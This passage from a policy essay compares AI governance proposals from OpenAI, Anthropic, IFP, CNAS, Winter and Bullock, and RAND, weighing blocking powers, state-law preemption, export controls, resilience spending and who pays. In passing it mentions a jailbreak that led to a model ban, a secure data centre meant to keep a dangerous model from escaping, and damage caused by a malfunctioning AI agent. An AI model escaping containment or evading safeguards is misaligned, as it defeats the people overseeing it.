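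Under the strictest version, Amazon's jailbreak would not by itself have justified the ban on Fable. Officials would have needed a formal finding of catastrophic risk and probably a judge's approval. That would have protected Anthropic from a decision made in a day, but it would also have constrained the agency if its own staff had spotted a real danger that the evaluator missed. Anthropic partly addresses this by suggesting temporary emergency orders that would lapse unless a court upheld them.

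Amodei explains the reasoning behind the framework in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Anthropic had supported transparency laws because nobody yet knew which stricter rules would help. Amodei concluded from Mythos that the risks were now clear enough to justify binding rules like those in aviation, where an aircraft must pass tests before it carries passengers. But AI lacks the settled tests that aviation has, which weakens the comparison, and an agency with the power to block models would sometimes block the wrong one.

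OpenAI's plan avoids that mistake but has the opposite problem. Khan notes that a developer could release a model against CAISI's advice, and that liability after a catastrophe does not undo it. In June, officials improvised with an export law, which weakens the argument that it is safer to give the government no power to block a release. A limited power with a right of appeal would probably have been better for both Anthropic and the public.

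In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described Anthropic's ideas as going far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. The gap had narrowed by September, when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws, so it combines the strongest part of Anthropic's plan with the part of OpenAI's plan that developers would like most.

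Anthropic would allow federal law to preempt state law only if the federal system were at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework, and only on the specific matters Congress chose to take over. A company that followed the federal rules could still be liable under state law.

### Four programmes from researchers

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop the tools to pace automated AI research. IFP responded with 23 recommendations. It chose measures that would cost little or bring clear benefits even if AI never fully automates its own research, and that would not put cautious companies at a disadvantage.

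Only two of the 23 directly concern resilience, but they are much more concrete than OpenAI's paragraph. For software, IFP suggests a three-year national effort to find and repair flaws in open-source code, and a project to translate hundreds of millions of lines of it into Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. For biology, it wants $80 million a year to add metagenomic sequencing to existing disease surveillance. It also recommends keeping factories ready to make new treatments, placing advance orders for antivirals that work against many viruses, and running large trials of indoor air-cleaning technologies.

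IFP also argues that better defences would let society tolerate more capable models before a slowdown became necessary. Developers that want to keep moving quickly therefore have a reason to support public spending on vaccines and software repair, and so do people who fear that no slowdown will ever happen.

Egan, Michaels and Withers wrote *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in November 2025, before Mythos. They ask the government to build three capacities: situational awareness (knowing what AI can do), policy agility (changing rules quickly) and incident response (containing the damage). Their nine recommendations include regular exercises with AI companies, reviews after each incident, and a plan for compulsory testing in case voluntary cooperation is not enough. They argue that preparation also protects the industry, because a disaster could set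 AI back as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power.

Contingency plans require little beyond officials' time, and one for jailbreaks might have prevented the worldwide ban on Fable. But most of the CNAS programme improves how the government itself reacts, and would not repair a hospital's software or build a vaccine factory.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare to regulate AI without regulating it heavily yet. Governments would gather information from developers, protect whistleblowers, build up testing, write definitions that officials can update quickly, and set voluntary standards for protecting models from theft. Winter and Bullock expect the burden on companies to be negligible and the cost to fall on taxpayers. That seems right for most of their proposals, but they also include mandatory testing before release, and a developer racing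 a rival would not consider a month's delay negligible.

They justify the spending by the possible size of the change. If AI might transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, they argue, then virtually anything that slightly improves the outcome is worth its cost. This argument is too broad, because it would justify a vaccine factory, a testing laboratory and many other projects, and a government with a limited budget couldn't use it to choose among them. Their more useful point, which Leicht and Phillips-Robins also make, is that governments must start building capacity before the risks are unmistakable.

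Amodei thinks this approach, which only preserves future options, is no longer enough, though for several years it was all that seemed politically possible. The two positions still overlap, because an agency with the power to block a model would need the staff and information that Winter and Bullock want to put in place first.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper, Jackson (2026) argues for resilience in terms of national competition. The paper draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that complex, tightly connected systems will have accidents however good their safety devices are. If AI accidents become normal, the country that gains most from AI will be the one with the most benefit left after losses from accidents, which may not be the one that built the best model first.

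Jackson's competitive argument is strong if AI accidents are frequent and costly, but weak if their costs stay small. Suppose AI brings two countries $100 billion a year each. Accidents cost the leader $96 billion a year and its better-prepared rival 5% less, about $91 billion. The leader keeps $4 billion a year and the rival nearly $9 billion, so even if the rival starts two years later, it overtakes the leader's total in under two more years. If accidents cost the leader only $20 billion a year, the rival would need 160 years to catch up with the same 5% advantage.

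Many of Jackson's measures need no new law. A household can keep some money in an account that its AI agent can't reach. A company can limit how many orders an agent may place in an hour, and a utility can keep manual controls. A city can find out in advance who has the authority to disconnect a data centre. But each firm's precautions are less effective if its suppliers take none, so firms may spend too little without coordination.

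| Programme | Main requests | Addressed to | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | National law overriding state laws; CAISI evaluations that cannot block; export controls; defence | Congress, CAISI and agencies across government | No sum given |
| Anthropic | Testing, outside evaluation and a way to block or deter releases; biological and cyber resilience | Congress, a federal agency and large developers | Compliance for developers; public and private investment in resilience |
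| IFP | 23 measures on transparency, CAISI, verification, resilience, chips and diplomacy | Congress, the White House, intelligence agencies, CAISI and developers | Includes $84 million a year for CAISI, $80 million a year for detecting pathogens and $37–345 million for a secure data centre |
| Egan and colleagues (CNAS) | Situational awareness, policy agility and incident response | Congress, White House offices, CAISI and the cyber agency CISA | Funding for CAISI; officials' time |
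| Winter and Bullock | Information, testing and flexible legal powers | Governments | Taxpayers' money; little burden on companies |
| Jackson (RAND) | Precautions against AI accidents at every level of society | Individuals, firms, utilities and governments | Spread among all of them |

### Which parts follow from residual risk

Spending on biological and cyber defence follows most directly from the argument. If some dangerous models will reach attackers whatever testers do, repairing software and detecting outbreaks early reduce the harm. The only further premise is that the money buys defences that work, which is fairly safe to assume for software repair and mask stockpiles.

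It is less safe for biology as a whole. IFP argues that attackers there mostly lack information and practical know-how, which AI can supply, while defenders mostly lack factories and equipment, which take time to build. If so, governments need preventive measures such as DNA screening as well as defence. OpenAI's aim that defence should grow faster than offence doesn't help them decide how much is enough. Khan objects that it has no metric, so nobody can manage or verify it. Congress could instead set narrower targets, such as the share of serious software flaws repaired within 30 days, or the number of infections before a laboratory detects an outbreak.

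The argument also supports information sharing. American law already protects companies that share signs of a cyberattack, and extending this to attacks involving AI would be a small change. OpenAI also wants legal certainty for sharing evaluation methods and best practices. Khan warns that competitors could use such exchanges to agree on when to release models and how strict to be. Extending protection that far would require evidence that antitrust law is now preventing useful cooperation.

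The limit on federal purchases protects the government's own computers but does not stop a criminal from using a downloaded model. It needs a recognised evaluation that small companies can obtain, or agencies will buy only from a few large developers. Once such an evaluation exists, the limit is one of the easiest parts of the package to carry out, because the government already decides what it buys.

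The case for export controls needs two more premises. The first is that dangerous capabilities reach attackers largely through Chinese developers, which is plausible while those developers publish the best open-weight models. The second is that having fewer chips would slow those developers enough to matter. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing as China and that this gives it a lead of roughly eight months. Tighter controls could raise the ratio above 100 and add several months to the lead. Stopping Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones would add another seven months, according to an American industry estimate. In IFP's best case, all the measures together would produce a lead of more than two years.

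Those estimates are uncertain, and the eight-month starting point may be too long, since Raschka found a much shorter lag for the best Chinese open-weight model. A shorter lag does not prove that tighter controls would fail, because the existing ones have gaps. According to IFP, the White House has asserted that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was trained on advanced Nvidia chips rented through cloud services in Thailand.

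Even strict controls would only delay a given capability. IFP thinks better methods may be cutting the computing needed for training at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a developer that lost nine-tenths of its chips would reach the same capability at most about a year later. That year could be very valuable, but only if people used it for work like repairing software or building a vaccine factory.

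IFP hopes a longer lead would let American companies move computing from automated research to safety work and useful products. This is the weakest premise, because none of its recommendations on chips requires them to do so, and they could instead use the lead to build stronger models sooner. Export controls belong in a resilience programme only if the same law also pays for the defences. Otherwise, they have to be justified as industrial or military policy.

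The case for more electricity and data centres depends on even more steps. More power has to produce more computing, more computing has to extend the American lead, the lead has to give the country more time, and somebody has to use that time for defence. If each step had a 70% chance of working, all four would work about 24% of the time. There may be good economic reasons to build power lines, but residual risk adds little to the case for them. The secure data centre that IFP recommends would help more directly, because testers could use it to study a dangerous model with less chance of its escaping.

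Preemption does not reduce residual risk by itself. The case for it depends on the premises that differing state laws impose a serious burden, that the federal replacement works at least as well, and that states would not have found better rules. The first premise is weak at present. OpenAI argues that the laws in California, New York and Illinois share common requirements, which makes them easy to copy but also lets a company comply with all three without much trouble. The burden could grow if other states adopted different requirements. The second premise is not yet true, because CAISI lacks both the methods and the authority. The third conflicts with OpenAI's own praise of states as laboratories.

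The idea that no single institution can catch everything is, if anything, a reason to keep state officials as a second check. OpenAI itself warns against relying on one gatekeeper for evaluations. A time limit would make preemption less risky. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes one in the draft Great American AI Act, a bill that a safety group criticised for doing too little about advanced AI. Anthropic's condition for preemption is better because it depends on how strong the federal system is rather than on a date.

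### Who gains from the proposals

OpenAI would gain from much of its blueprint. One national law would be cheaper to follow than many separate ones, and public investment in computing and energy could lower the company's costs. Export controls would hold back its Chinese competitors, and governments that want AI-enabled defence would buy it from companies like OpenAI. However, the company also accepts compulsory testing and opposes blanket protection from liability.

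Anthropic would gain from export controls and sales of defensive AI. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The rules' size thresholds weaken that charge by exempting small companies, but a company growing past them would face new costs just as it began to compete with Anthropic. Amodei also promises "substantial financial backing" for the company's proposals, so they may get more attention in Congress than equally good ideas from groups with less money.

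The think tanks have interests too, since they gain influence and funding when governments worry about AI. Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs give away part of their wealth, paid for the CNAS report, though CNAS says it keeps sole control of its conclusions. IFP is developing its own resilience projects and would gain standing if the government adopted them. RAND does much of its work under government contracts and could win more from a national resilience programme, which would need a lot of research. These interests don't make a recommendation wrong. The case for preemption is weak because its premises are weak, regardless of who proposes it.

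### Who pays for resilience

Resilience can move costs from the companies that create a risk to the people exposed to it. If a new model makes attacks cheaper, its developer collects the revenue while hospitals, schools and volunteer programmers pay for better security. Khan sees a version of this problem in OpenAI's definition of safety, which covers only catastrophic risks. That choice is defensible, but it gives most of the work to the government and leaves out harms such as fraud and privacy violations, for which a company might otherwise face continuing costs. Jackson deliberately doesn't address which groups within a country bear the costs, so the RAND programme doesn't answer this objection.

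Supporters reply that resilience works whatever the source of the threat. Repairing software can protect a server from somebody using a Chinese open-weight model, while fining an American developer cannot. Jackson adds that most resilience measures work even when nobody can tell whether a criminal, a foreign government or a malfunctioning AI agent caused the damage. Many also help with ordinary dangers, such as natural epidemics.

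This is a good reason to build the defences, but it does not settle who should pay for them. Similarly, a fire brigade puts out fires whatever the cause, but the city can still fine a landlord who disconnected the smoke alarms.

One option is a levy on frontier developers. IFP's figures for CAISI and pathogen detection add up to $164 million a year. If the developers had combined revenue of $100 billion, a levy of less than 0.2% would cover both. The levy would miss foreign developers whose models attackers can download for free, and it would make developers pay for protection against natural diseases as well. Both are reasons for taxpayers to contribute. Larger programmes, such as vaccine factories and hospital security, would need general taxation in any case.

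Liability also returns costs to developers, who have a reason to prevent harm if they expect to pay for it. It works badly when nobody can trace an attack to a particular model, and a large catastrophe could cost more than any company owns. Insurance would spread the cost, but Jackson doubts that ordinary insurers can price such risks. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, many people feared that insurers would stop covering terrorism for the same reason.

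The more serious worry is that resilience will replace binding rules. None of these programmes openly proposes that, and Jackson says the case for resilience is not a case against prevention. But it could still happen because of how Congress enacts a package. Preemption would last until Congress repealed it, while funding for masks, surveillance and CAISI would need approval every year. If Congress passed both in 2027 and cut the funding in 2029, developers would still have their relief from state laws after the public had lost its defences.

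Congress could prevent this by linking the override of state laws to funding, as it linked the drug regulator's fees to public funding. A clause could suspend the override in any year when CAISI lacked the money to complete its evaluations, or when funding for biological and cyber defence fell below a set level. Developers would then have their own reason to lobby for that funding.
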